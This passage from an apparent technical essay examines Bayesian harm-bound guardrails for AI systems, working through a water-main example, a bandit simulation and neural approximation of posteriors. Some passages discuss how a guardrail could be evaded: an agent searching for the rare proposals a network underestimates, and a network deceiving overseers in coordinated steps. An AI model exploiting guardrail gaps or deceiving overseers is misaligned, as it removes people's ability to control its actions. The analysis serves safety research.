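The divergence is also an average over everything the company records, most of which has little to do with harm. Suppose a leakage reading is high on 30 per cent of days, a pressure surge occurs on one day in 1,000, and a surge bursts the main half the time. The company has two theories with equal prior weights, and both give the correct frequency of surges.

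| Theory | High readings | Chance that a surge causes a burst | KL divergence from the truth, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on leaks | 30% | 10% | 0.0005 |
| Good on bursts | 35% | 50% | 0.0056 |
| Truth | 30% | 50% | 0 |

The theory that is good on leaks is eleven times nearer to the truth, because a small error every day adds up to more than a large error on one day in 1,000. The company at first correctly reports 50 per cent for a surge. The weighted rule switches to 10 per cent after about ten months on average, and the set rule with α = 0.025 does so after about two years.

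KL divergence is also fragile, because it is infinite if a theory rules out even one possible event, as with the capped theories of valve delays. Baraud (2022), in *From Robust Tests to Bayes-like Posterior Distributions*, considers a theory that fits perfectly except that one observation in ten billion comes from elsewhere. No sample of realistic size could reveal the difference, yet the divergence may be infinite, in which case a single such observation permanently eliminates the theory. He replaces the log-likelihood with statistics from robust tests. With high probability, the resulting distribution concentrates near the truth in total variation or Hellinger distance, if the prior gives enough weight to theories close to the truth. The constants in his bounds are large, and he leaves practical implementation to future work.

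### A documented failure

A class can be wrong in a way that looks harmless and still mislead the posterior for a long time. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested ordinary linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise. Their models used 0 to 50 inputs, or 0 to 100 in a second version, and assumed that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

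In the simulated data, only the first four inputs mattered, so the class contained the correct prediction formula, but its noise assumption was false. For each data point, the computer tossed a fair coin. On heads, it set all the inputs and the outcome to zero. On tails, it drew the inputs at random and added noise with a variance of 1/20. The nearest theory in the class used the right four inputs and had a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the variances for the two kinds of point.

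Averaged over 30 repetitions, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was roughly three times the best achievable, and it was overconfident, with actual errors larger than predicted. It eventually recovered, but much later with 100 possible inputs than with 50. In control experiments where the noise was the same everywhere, as the models assumed, standard Bayesian inference did very well, and the additional inputs made almost no difference.

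This happens because an average of many models need not resemble any of them. Models with different weights for the inputs agree where all the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average is narrow at these easy points and wide at the rest. That fits the data better than any single model with constant noise, so the posterior keeps its weight on a mixture of individually bad models. Both harm rules pick out single theories, so a guardrail that uses either rule would rely on one of these bad models.

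Even a company that found the nearest theory would underestimate the probability of some rare harms. Suppose harm means an outcome more than three of that theory's standard deviations above its prediction. Under that theory the probability of harm is 0.13 per cent, but at the noisy points the true probability is 1.7 per cent.

They address this by raising every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation moves the posterior less. Squaring the prior weights before picking the heaviest theory, as in the countable case, amounts to a learning rate of one half. They choose the rate by how well single theories drawn from the posterior predict each next observation. This worked in nearly all their experiments, whereas choosing the rate by the usual Bayesian criterion did not.

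Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. Their graphs suggest that with infinitely many possible inputs the posterior would never recover, but they don't prove it. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved permanent failure for a more artificial classification problem.

### Can the company check its class?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on LessWrong, argues that it is circular to check that the class contains the true theory before relying on the harm bound. For a system that works across open-ended domains, checking that some theory in its class describes the world in enough detail to predict harm amounts to checking that its model of the world is adequate. But the bound was supposed to let people do without an adequate model. The note adds that there is "no graceful degradation" if the assumption fails, and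 it presents these problems as work still to do rather than as a refutation.

The objection is too strong when the data can show that the class is wrong. With the 40 and 80 per cent theories, the company would see about 500 incidents in 1,000 runs. The nearest theory predicts 400, give or take 15, so an ordinary statistical test, which does not require a safety guarantee, would show that the class is wrong.

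When the class does not contain the true theory, the harm estimate sometimes worsens only gradually. If the posterior concentrates on a theory whose KL divergence from the truth is κ, then by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between them is at most √(κ/2). As with flexible classes, the harm probability in a context that makes up a fraction q of the data is then off by at most √(κ/2)/q. For the prototype, κ is 0.0204 and q is 1, so the margin is 10.1 percentage points. Adding this to the reported 40 per cent gives a valid bound of 50.1 per cent.

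But the company has to know κ to use that margin, and for a context that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the same κ gives a margin far above 100 per cent. A test on past readings won't reveal a missing theory that matches them all and differs from the theories in the class only at a pressure nobody has tried. The circularity objection therefore still holds for rare contexts and untried pressures, where a guardrail is most needed.

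### A class of all programs

Another answer is to make the class so large that nobody has to check whether it contains the true theory. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require that at least one causal model in their class is correct. To support this, they let a model be any description in natural language, mathematics or computer code, of any length, with a prior that falls exponentially as descriptions get longer. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Every known scientific model would then be in the class.

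This is a good reply to the circularity objection, because the class contains every computable theory by construction. But the reply assumes that the world follows a computable theory, which the Church–Turing thesis doesn't establish. If no program could compute the true incident rate, the true theory would again have no prior weight, although the class would contain theories with rates arbitrarily close to the true one.

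A larger class leaves less prior weight for the true theory. Under such a prior, a program of L bits has a weight of about 2^(−L). If the true theory of the water main takes 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of plain text, its prior weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the data can distinguish it from a short rival, about 8,200 runs make up for this low weight at the rig's drift of 0.084 per run.

The set rule performs much worse. Its guarantee requires a cut-off α below δ times the true theory's prior weight, so for 95 per cent confidence α must be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. A program could copy the true theory but add that any untried action is certain to cause harm. If the addition takes 100 bits, this program has about 10⁻³⁰ of the true theory's weight, and no data from actions already tried will reduce that share. The program therefore stays in the set for ever, and the guardrail blocks every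 new action.

The weighted rule would ignore that program unless the true harm probability were below about 10⁻³⁰, but it can understate the harm. If the correct account of harm takes five more bits than a simpler one that fits the data equally well, the simpler account has 32 times the weight, and the rule can understate the harm by a factor of up to 32. Each further bit doubles that factor.

The computational problem is even greater. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, and some of them run for ever. No general procedure can identify all of those, so no computer can calculate the exact posterior over all programs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that exact inference is typically intractable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list a possible way round the problem among their open questions, which is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, so that no single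 theory has to be right about everything.

Until such bounds exist, a real system can consider only a tiny fraction of the programs. If it examines a million of them, those million are its class in practice, and the company again has to ask whether they include the true theory.

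## A simulated bandit that can explode

In a simulation, the programmer can make sure that the class contains the true theory, and if the class is small, a computer can calculate the exact posterior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested both harm rules in such a simulation, using a bandit that can explode. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms with unknown payoffs.

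### The setup

The bandit has ten arms. Each arm has ten features, and each feature is on or off at random. A hidden list assigns each of the ten features a random bit, 0 or 1. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on and have a hidden bit of 1. The reward on any one pull is this average plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. For example, if only features 2, 5 and 9 are on for an arm, and the hidden bits are 1 for features 2 and 9 and 0 for feature 5, the arm's average reward is 2.

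The agent knows the features but not the hidden list. Its theories are the 1,024 possible lists, and it starts with equal prior weight on each. After every pull it updates the weights and chooses the next arm at random, mildly favoring arms with a high expected reward under its current posterior. An arm with an expected reward one unit higher is only about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes, each with new features and a new hidden list.

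Harm occurs when the reward on a pull exceeds a set level, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. This imitates situations in which something a user wants more of, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

In the 2024 preprint, the level in each episode is the average reward of the best arm, so that arm explodes on half its pulls. The 2025 version instead uses an estimate of the best arm's expected average reward, which is about 4.1 when averaged over all possible features and hidden lists. The next table shows how dangerous the arms are if the level is 4.1 in every episode.

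| Average reward of the arm | Share of arms | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance over 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 19% | 0.09% | 2% |
| 2 | 28% | 1.7% | 35% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% | 97% |
| 4 | 15% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 5 or more | 8% | 81% or more | over 99.9% |

### Four guardrails

Before each pull, a guardrail estimates every arm's harm probability and blocks the arms whose estimate is above a threshold C. If it blocks all ten, the episode ends. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare four ways of making the estimate:

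- the weighted rule
- the set rule, with several values of the cut-off α
- the posterior average of the harm probabilities under all 1,024 theories
- the true harm probability, which no real guardrail would know. They call this the cheating guardrail.

### Deaths and rewards

The 2025 paper plots the average deaths and rewards at several thresholds and describes the pattern in words.

| Guardrail | Small thresholds | Larger thresholds, up to 0.1 |
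|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no deaths | Many deaths at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths | Frequent deaths, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Set rule, α near 1 | Rarely blocks an arm, so frequent deaths but more reward | At 0.1, deaths come so early that the reward starts to fall |
| Set rule, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
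| Set rule, α near 0 | Blocks almost everything, so few deaths and little reward | The same |
| Weighted rule | About as cautious as the set rule with a low α | The same |

In the 2024 version, the agent died only slightly more often with the posterior average than with the cheating guardrail at larger thresholds. The two versions used the same rules but different explosion levels, so the ranking of the guardrails depends partly on that level.

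Many agents explode even when the guardrail uses the true harm probabilities, because the threshold limits the risk of a single pull and an episode can have 25 of them. If every pull had a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of an explosion during the episode would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the threshold would have to be about 0.002.

The result at a threshold of 0.1 is also sensitive to the explosion level, because average rewards are whole numbers. With a level of 4.1, the riskiest arms that the cheating guardrail allows have an average reward of 2, and 25 pulls of such an arm have a 35 per cent chance of an explosion. With a level of 4.3, arms with an average reward of 3 have a harm probability of 9.7 per cent, so the guardrail allows them too, and the chance over 25 pulls rises to 92 per cent.

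In their 2026 paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a large effect. Their safety argument therefore needs an additional assumption about the risk of the whole deployment. If the number of releases is limited, they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases.

### Why the weighted rule blocked so much

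The weighted rule's theorem requires i.i.d. data and distinct theories. This experiment's data are not i.i.d. because the agent learns as it goes, and its theories are not all distinct because some hidden lists are indistinguishable. For example, if every arm has either both of features 3 and 7 or neither, a list in which only bit 3 is 1 gives the same rewards as a list in which only bit 7 is 1. By a rough count, at most one episode in six has any such pair.

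Neither violation explains the caution. The agent chooses its next arm from the record alone, so every theory gives that choice the same probability, and the choice cancels from the posterior odds. Two lists that no reward can distinguish also give every arm the same harm probability, because harm depends only on the reward. Confusing them is therefore harmless, unlike confusing cast iron with ductile iron.

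The weighted rule blocks most arms at the start because it has no data. Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories have the same weight, so the rule uses whichever one gives the arm the highest harm probability, which is a theory in which every active feature adds to the reward. An arm with five active features gets a harm estimate of 81 per cent, although its average reward over all the theories is only 2.5. At a threshold of 0.1 and an explosion level of 4.1, the rule allows only arms with two active features or fewer, about one arm in 18. In 57 per cent of episodes there is no such arm, so the rule blocks every arm and the episode ends before the first pull.

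| Threshold | Weighted rule blocks every arm before the first pull | Posterior average does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% of episodes | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 57% |

Data can clear an arm, but only slowly. Suppose an arm's true average reward is 2. The weighted rule keeps blocking it while any theory that puts the average at 3 has more than about an eighth of the true theory's weight, because the harm probability under that theory is almost eight times as high. Each pull of the arm would provide, on average, half a unit of log odds against such a theory, so about four pulls would be enough to clear the arm. But the agent can't pull a blocked arm, so it has to learn about it from other arms that share its features. If the guardrail has blocked those too, the episode ends.

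The set rule with a very small α starts in exactly the same way, since it keeps all 1,024 theories and takes the highest harm probability among them. With α = 0.1, it keeps only ten. All the weights are equal at the start of an episode, so which ten it keeps depends on how the program breaks ties, not on evidence. If those ten happen to be lists with few 1s, almost every arm looks safe.

### A prior that is exactly right

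The posterior average does well here because the hidden list is drawn from the agent's own prior, which would seldom be true outside a simulation. The computer picks the list with equal probability from the 1,024 possibilities, and the prior gives each of them equal weight. Doob's theorem also assumes that the truth is drawn from the prior. As a result, of all the pulls to which the posterior average assigns a harm probability of 7 per cent, about 7 per cent will cause an explosion. So if the guardrail uses a threshold of 0.01, the chance of an explosion in 25 pulls is at most 22 per cent, averaged over episodes.

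If the prior were wrong, the posterior average would lose this property. Suppose each hidden bit had an 80 per cent chance of being 1, but the agent believed the chance was 50 per cent. Before the first pull, the posterior average harm probability for an arm with four active features would be 6.8 per cent, so a guardrail with a 10 per cent threshold would allow the arm. The real chance of an explosion, averaged over the hidden lists, would be 24 per cent. The weighted rule would give 45 per cent and block the arm.

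The cautious rules are meant for situations in which nobody knows whether the prior is any good. An experiment that always draws the truth from the prior can show how much reward these rules lose by being cautious, but it can show little of the benefit of that caution. Running the same bandit with a deliberately mistaken prior would be easy, and it seems the most useful change to the experiment.

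### How often the set rule overestimates harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also checked the set rule's bound directly. They let an agent choose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no blocked arms and no deaths, and recorded how often the set rule's estimate was at least the true harm probability.

Ville's inequality guarantees that this frequency is at least 1 − α ÷ (prior weight of the true theory), which here is 1 − 1,024 × α. For a guarantee of 95 per cent, α must be below about 0.00005. Once α is above 0.001, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the observed frequency was far above the guaranteed minimum.

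But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the rule usually underestimated the harm when α was large. The high overall frequency came from the safer arms, for which an overestimate matters least. (The 0.5 figure fits the 2024 definition of the explosion level. With a fixed level of 4.1, the arms closest to 0.5 have a harm probability of 0.45.)

One likely cause is that a theory has more room to underestimate a dangerous arm's reward than to overestimate it. Changing an arm's 1s to 0s lowers the estimate, and changing its 0s to 1s raises it. An arm with six active features and an average reward of 5 has five 1s and one 0. If α = 1, the set rule relies on one theory, which is arbitrary before any data arrive. A random list would give this arm an average reward of at least 5 only 11 per cent of the time. For an arm with six active features and an average reward of 1, a random list would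 give an average of at least 1 98 per cent of the time.

A guardrail should therefore be judged only on the dangerous actions, because when most actions are safe, a rule can have an excellent average score and still let through most of the dangerous ones.

### What would test the i.i.d. theorem

In his August 2024 post, Bengio described the simulation results as consistent with the theory. That is fair for the set rule, whose guarantee covers data of any kind. The simulation did not test the weighted rule's theorem, which does not cover the first 25 pulls of an agent that is still learning. MacDermott described the paper as "maths plus some toy experiments".

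The experiment also leaves out the hardest cases, in which the true theory is missing from the class, some harms don't show up in the reward, or a theory is too large to compute exactly.

Testing the theorem itself would need only small changes to the tightness test. That test already produced i.i.d. data, because its agent picked arms uniformly at random and so never changed its policy. But the test scored only the set rule and stopped after 25 pulls.

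A direct test would run as follows:

1. Draw the features and the hidden list, and merge any lists that give all ten arms the same average rewards, so that all the theories are distinct.
2. Pull arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, for 1,000 pulls or more.
3. After every pull, compare the weighted rule's estimate for each arm with the true harm probability.
4. Record the last pull at which the estimate was too low for any arm, and the pull after which all ten estimates are exact.
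5. Repeat for thousands of hidden lists, and report the dangerous arms separately.

After the merging, any two theories differ by at least 1 in the average reward of at least one arm. In the worst case they disagree about only one arm in ten, which makes their affinity 0.988. For 1,024 theories of equal weight, the formula for larger classes in the three-theory case predicts that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the weighted rule never underestimates the harm of any arm from pull 840 onwards. This number of pulls is more than 30 times the length of an episode in the published experiment. If two theories disagree about five of the arms, which is typical of lists that differ in one bit, 164 pulls are enough to separate them to the same standard.

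These waiting times are upper limits, and the rig's example suggests the real ones would be perhaps half as long. The simulation would show how much shorter they are and how serious the underestimates are in the meantime. Running it again with a learning agent and an active guardrail would separate the effect of the changing policy from the effect of a short record.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could make these changes, but nobody seems to have published a replication. A public log in *Youkad's workspace* lists 904 runs that score other harm estimates, such as quantiles and averages, without explaining the score. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies a related bandit problem in which a single action can do irreparable damage and the agent may abstain.

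## A neural network that approximates the posterior

The bandit has only 1,024 theories, so a computer can calculate every posterior weight. A class that could describe a real water main has far too many theories for that. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights. A guardrail built this way can be wrong because the exact posterior differs from the truth (a data gap) or because the network's output differs from the exact posterior (a network gap).

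More i.i.d. data close the data gap under the conditions of the 2025 theorem. The theorem does not cover the network gap, which takes more computation to close. On the rig after eleven clean runs, the exact weights of the three theories are 0.833, 0.163 and 0.003. Even if a perfect network returned these weights, the weighted rule would still report 2 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent, and only more runs would correct the error. After 1,000 runs, the exact posterior almost certainly has nearly all its weight on the true theory, but a poorly trained network could still give the most weight to the 2 per cent theory. The company would then need to train the network further.

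### Training without knowing the truth

A network can learn the posterior from simulations alone. A program draws a theory from the prior, simulates a record from it, and has the network assign a probability to each theory that could have produced the record. The network's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the theory that the program drew. The program repeats this millions of times and adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. That average equals

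E[−ln P(τ | data)] + E[KL divergence of the network's weights from the exact posterior].

The network does not affect the first term. The second is zero only if the network reproduces the posterior, so lowering the penalty moves the network towards the posterior. For the rig, 83.3 per cent of simulated records with eleven clean runs come from the 2 per cent theory, so a network that gives that theory any other probability has a higher average penalty.

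This is called amortised inference, because the developer does the computation once, in training, and the network then handles each new record quickly. In his February 2024 post, Bengio stressed that a larger network and longer training can improve the approximation without any new observations.

### The weighted rule with approximate weights

Let q be the network's weight for a theory, and suppose for now that the harm probabilities are exact. The lower bound from the three-theory case still holds with q in place of the exact weights, so the weighted rule's report is at least

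q(true) × harm(true).

With exact weights, this lower bound approaches the true harm probability, because the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1. The network's weight for the true theory may not tend to 1. If that weight is 0.001, the reported probability could be as low as a thousandth of the true harm probability, and if it is zero, the company has no bound.

The rule tolerates inaccurate weights as long as the true theory has the largest weight. Suppose the total variation distance between the network's weights and the exact ones never exceeds 0.4. Once the exact weight of the true theory stays above 0.9, the network's weight for that theory stays above 0.5. It then outweighs every other theory, so the report is at least the true harm probability. If the network's estimate of each theory's harm probability is also off by up to 2 percentage points, the report can be at most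 2 points too low.

The difficulty is the word "never". Training controls the average error over simulated records, and the true theory generates only a fraction of those records, equal to its prior weight p. If the average KL divergence is κ, the average over the true theory's own records could be as high as κ/p. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of 0.4 requires a divergence of at least 0.32, so by Markov's inequality the network is that far off on a record from the true theory with probability at most

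κ ÷ (0.32 × p).

For κ = 0.01 and a prior weight of 0.3, this is about 10 per cent. For a true theory with a prior weight of one in two million, it is below 100 per cent only if κ is less than about one in six million.

Doob's argument also starts from an average over the prior, but that average is exactly zero, so every theory's failure probability must be zero too. A small positive average still allows complete failure on any theory with a small prior weight. *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026), which describes a network that finds the variables an outcome depends on, proves that a good average over simulated tasks does not by itself guarantee good results for one fixed truth.

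### The set rule with approximate weights

The set rule depends on small weights, so a small error in them can matter a great deal. After 25 clean runs on the rig, the true theory's exact weight is 5.6 per cent, and the set rule with α = 0.025 reports 10 per cent. If the network gives the true theory a weight of 2.4 per cent instead, the theory drops out of the set and the report falls to 2 per cent. An error of about three percentage points would be an excellent result in most tests.

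If the company knew that the network never understates a weight by more than a factor of four, it could keep the set rule's guarantee by dividing α by four. But it has no obvious way to establish such a bound, and if the network gives a theory zero weight, no positive cut-off will include that theory.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. For example, a theory with a posterior weight of 0.025 turns up once in 40 samples on average, so the company needs about 120 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With the cut-off of 5 × 10⁻³⁰³ from the class of all programs, no sampler could find every theory in the set.

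The weighted rule's choice is easier to find. In his 2024 post, Bengio proposed training the network to sample theories on the assumption that the action causes harm. Each theory then appears in proportion to its weight times its harm probability, so the weighted rule's choice is the most common sample. In the first table of theories about the main, the hairline crack has only 5 per cent of the weight but would make up 25 per cent of these samples.

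### Three kinds of error

Bengio divides the network's mistakes into three kinds. Missing theories have a large exact weight but a small weight in the network, spurious theories have a small exact weight but a large weight in the network, and some of the right theories have slightly inaccurate weights. He thinks further training can fix inaccurate weights, and confidence intervals can cover the remaining error. Spurious theories don't worry him too much, because they could only make the system reject more actions than it should, but he considers missing theories the serious danger.

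His view of spurious theories depends on the rule. Suppose the old main has a corroded joint, and raising the pressure causes harm with probability 0.25. After years of readings, the exact posterior assigns probability 0.90 to the corroded joint, 0.08 to worn seals (harm probability 0.10) and 0.02 to a sound pipe (harm probability 0.01). The table shows five networks and what a guardrail would get from each.

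| Network | Its weights | Weighted rule | Set rule (α = 0.025) | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | As above | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Inaccurate weights | Joint 0.60, seals 0.30, sound 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Spurious hairline crack (harm 0.40) | Crack 0.50, the others halved | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Spurious new lining (harm 0.05) | Lining 0.85, the others cut to 15% of their weights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
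| Corroded joint missing | Seals 0.80, sound 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious crack makes every method more cautious, as Bengio expected, but the spurious lining does not. The lining has more than five times the corroded joint's weight, so its product of weight and harm probability is larger, and the weighted rule reports a fifth of the true harm probability. With a threshold of 0.20, the guardrail would approve the action. The set rule keeps the corroded joint and blocks the action. Bengio's claim therefore holds for the set rule unless the spurious theory has almost all the weight. Here it would need about 97 per cent to push the true theory below the cut-off.

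The company can catch the spurious lining if its theories are explicit enough to compute likelihoods from. It can take every theory to which the network gives noticeable weight, multiply the theory's prior weight by its likelihood on the real record, and rescale the results. This corrects inaccurate weights and nearly eliminates spurious theories, as long as at least one of the theories included fits the record well.

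It does nothing about missing theories, because a theory that the network hardly ever proposes doesn't get onto the list. Bengio suggests a second, more exploratory sampler that looks for theories the network leaves out. He also wants the network to consider every theory that people have written down, so that it could omit only theories that people had missed too. For a water main, engineers can easily add each known type of pipe failure to the list by hand.

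Luo's network shows how training can lead a network to miss some variables. At first the simulated tasks gave little weight to variables that matter only in combination with another variable, and the network detected such variables 6 per cent of the time. Detection rose to 36 per cent when Luo gave these cases more prior weight, and then to 52 per cent with a larger network, so changing the prior helped more than adding computation.

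An agent that searches for mistakes makes every kind of error worse. In the 2025 theorem, a single N covers all contexts, because the exact weights do not depend on what the agent proposes. A network that estimates harm for each proposal separately can be right about most of them and wrong about a few. If it badly underestimates the harm of one proposal in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 random proposals has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, and more i.i.d. data would not necessarily lower that chance. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this among their open problems.

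### How large the network gap is in practice

Researchers can measure the network gap directly when they know the posterior or can approximate it very well. Luo compared SelectPFN's estimates of the probability that each variable affects the outcome with exact posterior values computed by enumeration, and found them close.

The most detailed measurements come from Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* They simulated tables with four input columns and a yes-or-no outcome, and trained networks to predict the outcome for new rows. For comparison, they approximated the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a long random walk that visits explanations in proportion to their posterior weight. They ran 24 of these walks for each of 512 test tasks.

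On average, the networks came very close to the reference, but the gap did not shrink as fast as the posterior sharpened. With 64 rows of data, the network's KL divergence from the pooled reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain, and with 4,096 rows it was 5.5 times. At 4,096 rows, the network's prediction was outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of the inputs. This is awkward for a guardrail, because the i.i.d. theorem requires a long record.

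The errors were also unevenly spread. The worst tenth of the inputs accounted for 60 to 66 per cent of the total divergence at 64 rows and for over 80 per cent from 1,024 rows upwards. A routine calibration check would have missed this, because the network was almost perfectly calibrated on average. When Hülskamp and colleagues scaled the inputs up by factors of 1.5 to 3, making them unlikely under the training distribution, the network gap grew at every sample size from 64 rows upwards. At 4,096 rows it was larger than the data gap.

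They also trained several networks from different random starts and on different simulated data. For one architecture, training on more than about 10,000 simulated data sets reduced the share of predictions on which two networks disagreed only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent. Enlarging the networks sixfold lowered this share from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent. Disagreement between networks is a useful warning for a guardrail, but agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is correct, because the networks may share an error.

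For some problems, longer training does not narrow the gap. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks with a known posterior over several classes of rules. It compared the network's uncertainty, measured in bits, with the uncertainty the evidence justified. For some kinds of rule, such as multiplication by a constant, the error fell to between 0.009 and 0.12 bits. For others, such as higher-degree polynomials, it stayed between 1.05 and 1.28 bits from the first evaluation to the last. The gap also depends on the architecture. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers matched the exact posterior closely, while simpler networks of comparable size did not.

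Matching the amount of uncertainty is not enough for a guardrail. A network that assigns probability 0.9 to the sound pipe and 0.1 to the corroded joint has the same uncertainty in bits as one that swaps the two probabilities.

### Safety relative to the posterior

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues build their 2026 safety argument around the network gap. They fix the data set and train the network to match the posterior given those data. More computation brings the network closer to this posterior, while more data would change it. The training objective must be zero if the network reproduces the posterior on every question it may face, and positive otherwise. Whether the network will work on new cases then depends on how well training minimises the objective.

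The network takes a question and returns a probability, which should match the posterior average over all theories, without listing the theories or their weights. If its implicit weights are within a total variation distance ε of the exact ones, and its harm probabilities under each theory are right, its average is off by at most ε. Under the 2025 assumptions, the exact posterior average differs from the true harm probability by at most 1 minus the true theory's weight, so the network's total error is at most the sum of these two bounds. With ε = 0.03 and a weight of 0.95 on the true theory, the network's answer is within 8 percentage points of the true harm probability.

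But the posterior average isn't designed to be an upper bound on the probability of harm, and it can be too low when the data can't distinguish the theories. Suppose that the old main is either cast or ductile iron and has a 1 per cent chance of bursting if the company leaves the pressure alone. At 7 bar, the posterior average probability of a burst is 14 per cent, and the true probability is 30 per cent. With a threshold of 3, which is about a twentyfold rise in the odds of harm compared with abstaining, the 2026 guardrail lets the answer through because the odds rise only 16-fold under the posterior, although they rise 42-fold under the true theory.

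When harm is measured against abstaining, a rise in its probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, because both multiply the odds by ten. To avoid infinite log-odds, the paper replaces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed minimum or maximum, so rises that stay below the minimum do not count. The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. If the pressure is already rising dangerously and the proposed action would lower it, abstaining is the risky option, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

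They do require the class to contain at least one causal model that reproduces the true distribution when one conditions the prior on it. Whether anyone can check this realizability requirement is as contested here as for any other class. The argument that the network will be accurate about the world uses this requirement, along with the requirement that the data be informative. The safety theorem does not use it, because a posterior over a class of wrong theories is still a well-defined target for a network.

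### The limit result and what it assumes

An appendix to the 2026 paper gives the simplest version of the safety argument. Let a be the increase in the log-odds of harm when the company runs the guarded system instead of always abstaining. The posterior, not the truth, supplies the probabilities for this calculation. Let A be the largest increase that the designers accept. As computation grows without limit,

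a(guarded network) → a(guarded exact posterior) ≤ A.

The inequality on the right is an assumption, which the paper calls guardrail adequacy. It must hold for the whole series of answers, since many small risks can add up. The argument establishes the convergence on the left, assuming also that the network approaches the posterior on the questions it will be asked in use.

The second assumption allows exceptions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that the share of questions with a noticeable error tends to zero, counting each question by how often it comes up. From this they prove that confident mistakes become rare, such as the network giving a harm probability below 5 per cent when the posterior gives more than 10 per cent. They acknowledge that a rare question may still get an overconfident answer after any finite amount of training. An agent that seeks out such questions changes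 how often they come up, so the company would have to include that search when it measures the share of questions with a noticeable error.

The guardrail's threshold causes a smaller problem when releasing an answer raises the log-odds by exactly the threshold under the posterior. The ideal guardrail withholds that answer, but a network whose estimate approaches the threshold from below would release it at every stage of training. A safety margin fixes this, and the paper recommends conservative margins to allow for approximation error.

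Its main theorem covers the period before the limit, when the network still makes errors. It groups possible networks by their training loss and bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and the second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the product is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and because training never rewards a network for the consequences of its answers.

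The argument is plausible for a system that would have to deceive its overseers hundreds of times to succeed. It does not help the water company, because a single underestimate can burst a main. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and LawZero's announcement also excludes "one-off honest mistakes". To guard against a burst main, the company would have to rely on the limit result instead.

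In practice, neither number in the product can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous networks with a similar loss would refute the claim that such networks are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The paper also leaves open what happens when several such predictors interact, and whether someone could choose the prior or the data so that an honest posterior leads people towards harm. Most importantly, its theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards.
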